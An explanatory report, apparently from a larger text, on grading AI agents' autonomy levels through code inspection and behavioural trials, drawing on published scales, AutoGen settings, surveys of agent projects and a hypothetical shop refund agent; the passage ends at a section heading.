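# Code inspection and behavioural testing as ways to measure the autonomy level of AI agents

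## What an autonomy level is meant to measure

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale for how far an agent acts without human involvement. Commercial agents write software, search the web and answer customers, and they differ a good deal in how much they do before a person has to step in. One coding assistant proposes a line and waits for the programmer to accept it, while another turns a bug report into a finished fix overnight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that rule-makers need such grades because they will otherwise hold very different agents to the same standard, creating needless barriers for some and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

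There are two main ways to grade an agent's autonomy. In code inspection, a grader reads the agent's code, configuration and documentation without running it. In behavioural testing, a grader watches what the agent does, either in everyday use or in behavioural trials (runs on a set task, with a record of the agent's actions and its requests to people). The two methods can give the same agent different levels, sometimes because one result is wrong, but often because the methods cover different things.

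### The parts of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. A hypothetical example is an online shop's refund agent, which reads orders, emails customers and pays refunds.

The agent's model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. It can affect the world only through the orchestration code around it, which passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and determines when it stops or asks a person. When a customer complains, the code passes the complaint to the model, the model requests the order record, and the code fetches the record and returns it to the model. The process continues in this way, and the shop has set no limit on the number of turns.

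The refund agent can affect things outside the conversation only through its tools. A tool permission is a setting that determines which actions the agent may take, and on which data or systems. This agent may read orders, send email and pay out money. An approval gate is a point at which the software holds an action until someone accepts it. The refund agent has one gate: refunds above 100 dollars wait until a clerk clicks to accept them, while smaller refunds go straight through. The shop has also given the agent a separate, ungated tool for issuing store credit. The software keeps logs of what the agent did, which don't block any actions but allow someone to reconstruct a case afterwards.

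A gate is only one way to involve a person in the work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which occurs at a predetermined step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, in which the agent itself decides to stop, for example because its inputs contradict each other. The clerk's click is a checkpoint. If the model cannot tell whether a parcel arrived and asks the clerk before refunding 30 dollars, that is an escalation. Someone who reads the code can in principle find every checkpoint, but the code alone is seldom enough to predict how often the agent will escalate, because that depends heavily on the model.

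### Permitted autonomy, exercised autonomy and capability

Permitted autonomy is the independence that an agent's code and settings allow, and exercised autonomy is the independence the agent shows in trials or in use. The refund agent is allowed to pay a 40-dollar refund without anyone's consent. If it asks the clerk about each one anyway, its permitted autonomy over small refunds is high but its exercised autonomy is low. Changing the model could immediately raise its exercised autonomy to the permitted level without any change to the settings.

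Capability differs from autonomy in that it measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, regardless of who supervises it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores well on benchmarks but has low autonomy because its developer makes it consult the user before every action. They also describe an agent with limited capability and high autonomy, which has only a calculator and performs large volumes of calculations in the background of an application without supervision. An agent can also exercise more autonomy than another on the same task without being more capable. For example, an agent that handles a difficult refund dispute without asking for help and pays the wrong person exercises more autonomy than one that asks the clerk a single question and resolves the dispute correctly.

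People confuse autonomy with capability partly because researchers already know how to test capability. The usual benchmark scores an agent on how many of a set of tasks it completes; OSWorld, for example, has 369 tasks on ordinary desktop and web software. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, Lassiter and Bent (2026) observe that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The confusion has consequences for safety. Several AI companies treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks by itself, such as earning its own revenue, as a warning threshold. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one click of approval carries much the same risk as an agent that succeeds alone. A pass-or-fail score for unaided work would put only the second agent over the threshold.

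Safin and Balta rate the harm an agent could do on a separate scale, which they call agency. The scale runs from models that only reason over supplied text to systems whose actions, such as payments, are hard to undo. In their account, whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorised it. The refund agent therefore has the same high agency above and below the 100-dollar line, although its autonomy differs.

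### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they grade it by the role left to the user. To separate autonomy from capability, they describe the same hypothetical agent handling the same request at every level and change only the user's role. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer's graphical interface. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

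| Level and role | How the work on the request goes | Controls the level requires | Products and prototypes at this level, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests search terms, summarises and completes code | User plans; agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Both draft the plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
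| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, meets a blocker or wants a sign-off | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | The agent delivers the report; the user can read its logs | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

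At L2 the user can take over the agent's work at any moment and rewrite it. At L3 the user may have no way to do this and have to ask the agent for changes instead. L3 and L4 are harder to tell apart. Before writing up its findings, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent would already have chosen a short document in bullet points and would ask only for confirmation. An L5 agent does not ask for confirmation. It works through an obstacle or changes its approach to avoid it, and the only input the user can give is to switch it off.

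Some of these criteria are software features, such as a takeover button, an approval dialogue or an off-switch, which a grader can look for without running the agent. Others concern the agent's behaviour. An agent could use the same text box to ask an open question, as at L3, or to present a proposal the user can only accept or reject, as at L4, and which it does may depend on the model. An agent that never uses its working feedback box looks like L5 to an observer, but it lacks the closed design that defines L5. So although Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision, their descriptions of the levels combine permitted and exercised autonomy. They think code inspection is a useful first step but cannot capture how agent and user interact. They propose assisted evaluation, a series of trials in which a standby user becomes more involved until the agent succeeds. They also propose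 autonomy certificates, in which a third party states the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment.

It can also be unclear who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. Under this definition, the refund agent's user is the customer who writes in to complain. But the customer doesn't approve anything, and the shop is unlikely to want him to. The five roles make sense for the refund agent only if they describe the clerk. Many business agents probably work this way, with one person making the request and another approving the agent's actions, so a grader should state whose involvement the level refers to.

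### Scales that grade something else

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They divide it into six levels, adapted from those used for driving automation. At A.0, the system acts only as its principal (the person or system directing it) dictates. An A.1 system can carry out a single automated task and an A.2 system a range of them, with the principal ready to take over. At A.3, the system can do most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it can do everything without oversight.

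Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale grades what an agent can do by itself. If a developer swaps in a stronger model and leaves every gate in place, the agent may move up this scale because it can now do more tasks alone. Its level on the scale of user roles stays the same as long as the user's part does. The two scales partly overlap, since some of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades also mention what the principal must do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), the complexity of its goals, and its generality across kinds of task. Their full profile therefore includes information that a single autonomy level leaves out.

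Lassiter and Bent sort the published scales by what each one grades. They class Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as grading the agent's task performance, Feng and colleagues' as grading the user's role, and a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues as grading the AI's role, from tool to independent agent. They also describe a four-step scale from the OECD. On the first step, the system only recommends. On the second it acts if a human approves, on the third it acts unless a human stops it, and on the fourth it acts with no human involvement. The OECD scale fits single actions well, and it places the refund agent's actions on different steps. A 150-dollar refund belongs on the second step, and a 40-dollar refund belongs on the third or fourth, depending on whether the clerk has any chance to intervene.

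### Levels by design in driving and defence

Older fields have faced this problem and mostly settled it in favour of design. The best-known scale is the one for driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, which SAE International defines in the engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). One section heading begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", and SAE International's reason is that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, drawing on what it knows from design, development and testing, and the level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature and the driver each to do. At Level 3 the car drives itself but the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over; if that person falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3. A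 feature intended for Level 4, where the car needs no such backup, does not drop to Level 2 because a test driver supervises the prototype. The level also belongs to the feature in use rather than to the vehicle, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking. For every level from 1 to 4, a full description must include the conditions in which the feature is meant to work. Unlike most scales for AI agents, the driving levels are not presented as a ranking; SAE International calls them nominal and forbids fractions such as 2.5.

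The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, has engineers place software in one of five control categories. Category 1, "Autonomous", covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when no person or other controller could detect a fault and intervene safely in time. In category 2, independent safety mechanisms do have time to act. In category 3, the software's command needs a further controller to complete it, and in category 5 the software has no bearing on safety. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard, the safety consultant Smith (2012) has engineers start from an identified hazard and then work out how much control the software has over it. They combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to determine how much checking the software must undergo, from safety testing alone up to in-depth testing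 plus analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code. Engineers therefore assign the category before this testing, rather than deriving it from the results. The Department of Defense does not use SAE International's language of design intent, but its categories depend on what the system's structure lets the software do and on who can interrupt it, which comes close to permitted autonomy. The department explains that it does not rely on track records because the probability that a particular piece of software will fail is hard to determine and cannot be obtained from historical data.

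Neither precedent fully applies to AI agents. A car maker's intention is a reasonable guide to a feature that the same company designed, tested and described in an owner's manual. The developer of an AI agent often builds on another company's model, and the agent's settings may not enforce much of what the developer intends. "Designed to operate without the user" can refer to what the developer intended or to what the developer built, and permitted autonomy means only what the developer built.

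### When a level counts as wrong

Suppose an inspector reads the refund agent's code and grades it L4, because the only human role written into the software is the clerk's approval. A tester watches it handle a batch of complaints and grades it L3, because it kept asking the clerk how generous to be. Both grades can be correct if the inspector was grading permitted autonomy and the tester was grading exercised autonomy. The difference between the grades is useful because it shows that the agent consults the clerk more than it has to. The sleeping driver is a similar case. The feature is Level 3 by design, and an observer's report that the car travelled ten miles with no human ready to take over doesn't show that the manufacturer misclassified it.

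A grade is wrong only if it differs from the agent's true level on the quantity the grader set out to measure. A grader who infers high permitted autonomy from a high benchmark score may over-rate a capable agent that must pass a gate at every step. A grader who infers low permitted autonomy from a run of questions under-rates an agent that was free to act without asking. Under-rating is the worse mistake for a shop that wants to know how much money could leave without a human decision. A shop working out how many clerks to employ needs the exercised level instead, because the agent's questions take up the clerks' time whether or not the software required them.

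The claim "the refund agent is L4" is therefore incomplete. The level could describe what the agent's settings allow, in which case the claim is false if the inspector overlooked a way for money to reach a customer without the clerk. It could also describe how the agent behaved on the complaints used in the test, in which case the claim may be true of those complaints but false of next month's.

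## How a level is read from code and settings

An inspector grading permitted autonomy has to turn code and settings into a grade that a second inspector would also reach. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) sets out an explicit procedure for this. The procedure is meant to be cheap enough to use on large numbers of agents, and to let the grader avoid running an unfamiliar agent, since the run itself could do harm.

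The procedure is built around AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for making agents. A framework supplies ready-made orchestration code, which each application's developer adjusts through settings with fixed names. An inspector can therefore find where an application creates its agents, look up a handful of settings and match their values against a list.

### Five attributes and the settings behind them

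Cihon and colleagues grade an application on five attributes. Its impact depends on the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. Human oversight depends on orchestration (how the software directs the agents' turns), the human in the loop, and observability (whether anyone can see what the agents are doing). They grade each attribute as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

| Attribute and setting | Lower | Middle | Higher |
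|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: `code_execution_config` | Conversation only; set to False | Ready-made tools for specific actions; set to False, with a system message about executing functions | Any action that code can perform; not set to False |
| Environment: `use_docker`, `browser_config` | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power; Docker on, browser setting absent | A container shields the host machine; Docker on, browser setting present | Internet and host machine both open; Docker off |
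| Orchestration: `max_rounds`, `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | Fixed sequence; limit of 1 or less, or never called | Flexible but finite; limit above 1 | No set end; no limit |
| Human in the loop: `human_input_mode` | Agents always consult the user; ALWAYS | Agents consult the user about stopping; TERMINATE, or mixed values | Agents never consult the user; NEVER |
| Observability: search for `log`, `display`, `reply_func` | Dashboards or explanations for users; a display | Logs; logging, caching or tracing | No logs; nothing found |

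Code execution gets the highest grade for actions because an agent that can write and run its own programs is not limited to a fixed list of actions. Docker runs a program in a container, an isolated space from which the program cannot directly alter the host machine, but a program in an AutoGen container can still reach the internet by default.

AutoGen applications often contain several agents that send messages to one another, and the orchestration settings limit how long these exchanges can last. The AutoBuild extension can create new sub-agents without limit. When the human-input setting is ALWAYS, an agent asks for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can therefore receive the lower grade even if its agents can continue without human approval.

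Developers often leave settings out. For three of the attributes, a missing setting counts as high autonomy. An application scores higher on actions unless something turns code execution off, on orchestration if there is no limit on turns, and on observability if the search finds no logging. Scoring is less cautious for the other two attributes. A missing browser setting counts towards a lower grade, and an application scores higher on human involvement only if the developer has written NEVER.

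The inspector also has to know what the framework does when a setting is missing, which can change between versions. AutoGen announced that `use_docker` would default to True from version 0.2.8. An application that leaves the setting out may therefore run code on the host machine under an older version and inside a container under a newer one. Differences in spelling can also mislead the inspector. Cihon and colleagues list the group-chat limit as `max_rounds`, but the code in Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* uses `max_round`. A literal search for `max_rounds` would miss the limit in that code, and the inspector would then rate the application's autonomy too high.

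### Ten applications, three raters

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten applications. They took the five most-starred projects that depended on AutoGen and added five they considered significant. Three researchers graded each application, then agreed on a final score.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
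| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

(In their prose they write that no application scored lower on observability, but their list of scores has five there and none at the higher grade.)

Five of the ten, including AutoGen Studio and Composio, scored higher on actions, environment and human involvement. Their code lets an agent run any program on the host machine without consulting anyone. Letta and GPT-Academic show why the attributes need separate grades. Both scored higher on actions, environment and orchestration, but Letta's agents never consult the user, while GPT-Academic's always do.

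Cihon and colleagues conclude that developers mostly keep the framework's default settings, and they name Composio as an exception because it runs code outside Docker. Their scores fit this conclusion poorly, because seven of the ten applications scored higher on environment than AutoGen's default, which is to run code in a container. Some of the seven are platforms that let their users choose, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

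Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Take every pair of raters on every application, and let *A* be the share of pairs that gave the same grade. Let *C* be the share that would match if the raters handed out grades at random, using each grade as often as they really did; it equals the sum of the squared proportions of the grades. Then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

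A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly described as substantial agreement. The overall kappa was 0.64, but only orchestration and human involvement reached that range individually.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions may reflect the similarity of the applications more than a failure of the method. Suppose the raters' individual grades had the same distribution as the final scores. For actions, 80% of grades would be higher and 20% middle, so *C* = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that about 78% of pairs agreed. For orchestration, *C* = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean that about 80% agreed. The raters would then have agreed almost equally often on both attributes. Kappa would be lower for actions largely because most applications got the same grade, which left little room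 to agree beyond chance. Ten applications this similar cannot show whether raters can tell the grades of action apart.

The overall figure also deserves some caution, since it is well above 0.54, the plain average of the five separate kappas. Pooling can produce such a gap by itself, because raters then get credit for knowing that applications tend to score high on actions and low on observability.

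Some of the raters' disagreements came from the code. Developers can give an agent new actions through custom tools or a second framework, so the AutoGen settings do not list everything it can do. Raters also struggled to distinguish logs that help a developer fix bugs from displays that help a user follow the agent. An agent inside a container may still act on outside systems through APIs, which makes its environment harder to grade.

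Human involvement is harder to grade. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. Under the published flags, this mixture earns the middle grade, but the final score is higher for Dream Team and lower for GraphRAG. Perhaps the raters considered how much the person matters in each application. That is a sensible consideration, but the setting doesn't record it. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. They suggest the answer depends on which actions require approval.

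### Whether the flags still apply

The flags belong to version 0.2 of AutoGen. In January 2025, a month before Cihon and colleagues published their method, Microsoft released version 0.4, which Microsoft Research (2025) called a complete redesign. Microsoft's migration guide describes what replaced the old settings. The user proxy, an agent that stands in for the person, no longer has a `human_input_mode` and only takes the user's input. The developer controls human involvement by choosing whether to include this agent and when it gets a turn. Code execution has moved to a separate agent with its own executor, and a cap on turns can now be set as a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of messages.

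Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with Microsoft Agent Framework. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*, the company put AutoGen into maintenance mode, with bug fixes but no new features, and told customers to plan a move to the new framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April 2026.

Chaganti explains in *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* that developers using the framework can require approval for individual tools by marking them with `approval_mode="always_require"`. When the model calls a marked tool, the run ends before the tool executes, and the application passes the pending call to a person or a separate authorisation system. This is more useful to an inspector than one setting for a whole agent because it shows which actions wait for approval. But the inspector still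 has to trace who or what decides whether to approve each call.

The defaults have also changed. According to a copy of the migration documentation on Mintlify, AutoGen agents stop after one round of tool use by default, while Agent Framework agents continue automatically. Agents left on default settings can therefore have different permitted autonomy depending on the framework.

The original flags still work on applications that have stayed with version 0.2. They probably also work on AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen that remains compatible with the old code, according to codehalwell's *AutoGen to AG2 Migration Guide*. For anything newer, the five attributes are still worth grading, but the inspector needs a new list of settings for each framework and version.

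### The refund agent's profile

An inspector can grade the online shop's refund agent on the same five attributes, whatever framework the shop used.

The agent gets the middle grade for actions because its tools are all ready-made and it cannot run code. An agent with only a web-search tool would get the same grade, since the scale measures how open-ended the actions are, not how much is at stake in them.

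The environment grade depends on where the software runs. If the shop runs it in a Docker container with internet access, the environment gets the middle grade. The container protects the shop's server from the agent but not the shop's money, because the payment tool reaches the payment system from inside the container.

Orchestration gets the higher grade because the shop has not limited the number of turns. Observability gets the middle grade because the software keeps logs but has no display for the clerk.

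Human involvement is mixed, so it is graded middle, but that grade does not accurately describe any of the agent's payments. Graded separately, refunds above 100 dollars would be lower, while smaller refunds and store credit would be higher. An inspector who searched only the framework's settings might miss the 100-dollar rule, because a developer could easily have written it into the payment tool.

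The resulting profile is higher on orchestration and middle on everything else. Cihon and colleagues give no formula for combining the grades, and simply adding them can hide an important change. If lower counts as 1, middle as 2 and higher as 3, the refund agent scores 11 out of 15. If the shop then adds a limit of 50 turns and removes the clerk's approval, orchestration falls to 2 and human involvement rises to 3. The total is still 11, even though the agent can now pay out any refund without a human decision.

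If the clerk is treated as the user on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, large refunds are at L4 because the code requires the clerk to approve them. Small refunds and store credit are closer to L5 because the clerk can at most read the logs afterwards. An inspector who must give the whole agent one level can still defend L4, but the shop would also need a list of the actions that don't require approval.

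### How common the controls are

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, studied how developers keep agents within bounds. They read far more code than the AutoGen pilot covered, but did not assign autonomy levels. They searched GitHub for terms such as "coding agent" and "browser agent", and followed curated lists and related projects. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026, called a language model, contained something to run and gave the model at least one way to act. This left 157 projects, about two-thirds of them coding tools or personal assistants.

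The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, configuration and tests. They had to support every label with evidence from the repository, and they recorded what an agent could do separately from what restrained it. For example, a project with shell access (the ability to run commands on the computer) and an approval prompt got a label for each. The label for a control means only that the control exists, not that it works. Language models helped to find and summarise material, which people then checked. Dai and colleagues did not compute agreement between reviewers because the categories changed during the work, so it is unclear how closely a second team would reproduce their counts.

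| What the agent can do | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandboxing | Permission and policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | 148 | 137 (93%) | 103 (70%) | 98 (66%) |
| Reach files | 153 | not listed | 107 (70%) | 101 (66%) |
| Send data or trigger actions over the network | 156 | 143 (92%) | not listed | 102 (65%) |
| Gain new tools through extensions | 127 | 119 (94%) | not listed | 97 (76%) |
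| Control a web browser | 119 | 110 (92%) | not listed | 86 (72%) |

Sandboxing means running the agent's actions in a restricted environment, such as a container. Permission and policy rules set in advance which actions, files or tools the agent may use. The reviewers found no sandboxing in about three in ten of the projects whose agents could run commands.

The approval column probably overstates how often a person has to approve an action. Dai and colleagues count any mechanism that requires an explicit grant before a sensitive action. This includes the confirmation prompts in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, but also bearer authentication in Cherry Studio, where a program gains access by presenting a token and no person decides on each action. The count of 137 projects is therefore an upper limit on how many have an approval gate for commands.

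This breadth helps explain why the study's results differ from those of the AutoGen pilot, in which seven of ten applications never consulted the user. The two studies also recorded different things, since Cihon and colleagues looked at the value of a setting, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for a control anywhere in the project. Many projects contain both a gate and a way to run without it, and some gate one route to an action but not another. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, what a shell command is allowed to do depends on the approval and sandbox mode. An inspector can learn the range of autonomy such an agent permits from its repository, but needs the settings of a particular installation to find the level within that range.

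Test files can add to the evidence because they show whether the developers checked that a control stops what it should. Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 95 of the 157 projects. The developers of Browser Use, for instance, test that their agent cannot open prohibited domains. Only 8 projects had tests for hostile inputs such as prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file steers the agent away from what its user wants. An inspector who finds a control will therefore usually find no evidence that it holds when someone tries to get around it.

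### Grading products from their documents

Outsiders cannot read the code of most commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products, 23 of which are fully closed source. The researchers worked from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. Where they could, they opened accounts to look at the interfaces, but they did not test how the agents behave.

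They recorded 45 items of information about each product, 1,350 in all. Each of seven annotators was assigned certain items and recorded them for every product, which helps keep the grades comparable, and a second person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but sent substantive comments on only four products.

Staufer and colleagues graded autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five-role scale:

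- Chat assistants mostly fall at L1 to L3, because they take one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message.
- Browser agents fall at L4 to L5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, gives the user little chance to intervene once a task has begun.
- Enterprise platforms, on which a business builds its own agents, are at L1 to L2 during design and L3 to L5 once deployed.

An enterprise agent's autonomy level can change between design and deployment because a person may be present only during design. An employee first arranges triggers, actions and safeguards on a screen, sometimes with AI suggestions. After deployment, a new email or a change in a database can start the agent with nobody watching. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but the business can change this when it builds the agent. Automatically triggered agents can then work in the background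 without approval, which Staufer and colleagues grade L5. A buyer who looks only at the design screen would see a person making every decision and could easily under-rate the agent's autonomy.

The grades are rougher than those from code. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at L5, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent, so they seem to have graded it only on the absence of a human role. They also included only products at L2 or above, and equated L2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade for systems that do most tasks alone but need their principal for critical decisions. That description arguably fits L3, where the user is a consultant, better than L2, where the user is a collaborator who shares the work throughout. A one-level difference between products probably means little.

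Missing information is also harder to interpret in documents than in code. If a developer leaves out a setting, the framework uses a default that an inspector can look up. If a company's website does not mention approval, the product may or may not have it. Staufer and colleagues therefore wrote "None found" where they had no information and "None" where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 items. The grades can also become outdated, since a company can change a product's defaults in any update. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* dates the snapshot to 31 December 2025.

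### Permissions that combine

An inspector who grades settings one at a time can miss what they permit together. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes catching this with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analysis would examine an agent's prompts, tool descriptions, policies and workflow together.

Barke and Murali's example is an agent that issues refunds. A checker would first check whether each tool call is valid by itself, for instance whether the refund is above zero and no larger than the order. It would then check whether the details in the call come from a real source, such as an order record the agent has retrieved. Finally, it would work out every state the agent might reach, including some it never would in practice, and warn if any path led to a refund before the shop had received the returned item. The online shop's agent would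 probably fail this last check. Its only gate depends on the amount, so nothing in the software prevents a 40-dollar refund before the parcel arrives. Barke and Murali offer a research agenda and report no results from such a checker on real agents.

Security engineers usually follow the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the permissions its task requires. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that this is insufficient when one agent's output can shape what another agent does, because permissions that look harmless in each agent separately can be dangerous together.

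His analysis starts from a list of the actions assigned to each agent. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can message each other directly. The analysis then measures how widely their actions span the organisation, which Parisel represents as a tree with the whole company at depth 0, its main branches at depth 1, and so on. For two actions on different resources, the distance is

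*d* = *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four before the multiplier, so two resources in the same team count as much closer than two in different divisions.

If agent *U* can write something that agent *V* reads, the analysis takes the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. For agents that message each other, it considers all their actions. It draws an arrow from *U* to *V* if the largest distance reaches a threshold that the company has chosen. The effective autonomy of *U* is then the set of all actions assigned to *U* or to any agent that a chain of arrows from *U* leads to:

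*E*(*U*) = the union of *A*(*V*) over every agent *V* reachable from *U*, including *U* itself,

where *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to *V*.

In one of Parisel's invented cases, a finance agent can write to wire-transfer records and to a queue of signing authorisations. An engineering agent reads that queue and the manifest for a software release. Finance and engineering share a parent unit at depth 1 and the multiplier is 1.75, so the distance between the wire transfers and the manifest is 1.75 / 8, or about 0.219. That exactly meets the threshold, so the analysis draws an arrow from the finance agent to the engineering agent. The finance agent's own actions span only about 0.055, but its effective autonomy spans 0.219. Both agents stay below the example's single-agent limit of 0.5, but the analysis still flags them because the company's policy lets an agent with authority over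 the queue release the manifest, and the finance agent controls the queue.

The refund agent could be in a similar position. Suppose it records each payment in a ledger, and the shop adds a bookkeeping agent that reads the ledger and can pay suppliers. If the distance between the two agents' actions reaches the shop's threshold, the refund agent's effective autonomy includes paying suppliers, even though it has no tool to pay them. An inspector who read only the refund agent's permissions would miss this.

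Parisel intends effective autonomy as a worst case. An arrow means that one agent might influence another, even if it cannot give orders and no data has ever passed between them. The model leaves out conditional approvals, so the clerk's check on refunds above 100 dollars does not change the result. It also treats reading a record and deleting it as zero distance apart, because both actions concern the same resource. The company must supply the tree, the sensitivity labels and the threshold, and Parisel has not tried the method on a real organisation. Effective autonomy is a list of actions that takes no account of how far a person is involved in them, so it does not translate into a level from L1 to L5. An inspector can use it to see which other agents' permissions to read before grading a given agent.

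## How a level is assigned from trials

Code inspection can show that the refund agent is allowed to pay out 40 dollars without asking anyone, but it can seldom show whether the agent will do so. To find out, a tester has to run the agent and assign a level from the record of its behaviour. Some proposed methods grade how much the agent involves people, while others grade how difficult a task it can finish, which measures capability rather than autonomy.

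### Assisted evaluation

For an assisted evaluation, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the tester chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold *T*, such as 90% of tasks completed, and has a standby user ready, who can be a person or another AI agent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent on the tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches *T*, the agent is L5.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with the user as an approver, who accepts or rejects what the agent proposes.
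3. If it still falls short, widen the user's role with each new round: to consultant, who also gives preferences and advice, then to collaborator, who also does part of the work, and finally to operator.
4. Stop at the first round in which the agent reaches *T*. Compare the user's log of that round with the descriptions of the five levels, and assign the level that fits.

The tester needs the log because users may not keep to their role. A clerk who rejects a refund and explains what he would accept instead has given advice, so the round counts as L3 even if the tester planned it as L4.

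An L1 agent takes five rounds to grade this way. To save money, the tester can start at the level where the agent probably belongs, then reduce the user's involvement if the agent succeeds and increase it if the agent fails. An L2 agent takes four rounds if the tester starts at the top level but only two if the tester starts at L2, since the agent succeeds with the user as a collaborator and then fails with the user as a consultant. The shortcut assumes that extra help never makes an agent do worse. Feng and colleagues offer the whole procedure as a sketch and report no trials of it.

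### How the threshold sets the level

Some invented numbers for the refund agent show how much depends on *T*. Suppose it correctly handles 97.5% of the complaints that never reach the clerk's gate, and that 20% of the complaints in the test call for a refund above 100 dollars. With no clerk present, the large refunds wait indefinitely and count as failures. The agent's score alone is

0.80 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.78.

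Once a clerk is there to approve, suppose the agent does equally well on large refunds. Its score rises to 0.975.

| Threshold *T* | Alone (0.78) | With a clerk who approves (0.975) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Passes | Not run | L5 |
| 0.90 | Fails | Passes | L4 |
| 0.98 | Fails | Fails | L3 or below |

The agent, its software and the complaints are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues do not recommend a value for *T*, so two testers could both follow the procedure correctly and report different levels. A level from assisted evaluation is therefore hard to interpret unless its threshold is given. The mix of complaints also affects the score, since having fewer large refunds would by itself raise it.

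The L5 grade is also odd because the user of an L5 agent can intervene only by switching it off, whereas the refund agent stopped for the clerk on every large refund. The tester could count all of those cases as tolerable failures because the threshold was 0.75.

Feng and colleagues require an L5 agent to achieve "at least *T* on all main tasks", which could mean an average over the tasks or a separate pass on each one. If the tester repeats every task several times and requires a pass on each task, a 150-dollar refund scores zero without the clerk, so the agent cannot be L5 at any threshold above zero. This stricter reading suits agents whose gates cover only some of their actions, but one badly written task could lower the overall grade.

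A second difficulty is that the procedure grades how much help an agent needs, and a weaker agent needs more. Suppose the shop switches to a cheaper model that correctly handles only 70% of complaints, with or without approvals, but 92% when the clerk explains which returns policy applies. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent drops from L4 to L3, although nobody has changed its permissions or gates. The level therefore depends partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues meant to keep separate from autonomy.

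An agent can also ask for help it doesn't need. In the first round nobody answers, so the result depends on what the orchestration code does when no reply comes. If the software waits, the task fails and the agent moves down a level. If the software continues after a delay, as AutoGen can when the developer has set an automatic reply, the same agent may pass as L5. A tester who wants to know how often the agent asks for help should have the user present from the start and count the requests.

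### The hardest task an agent can finish

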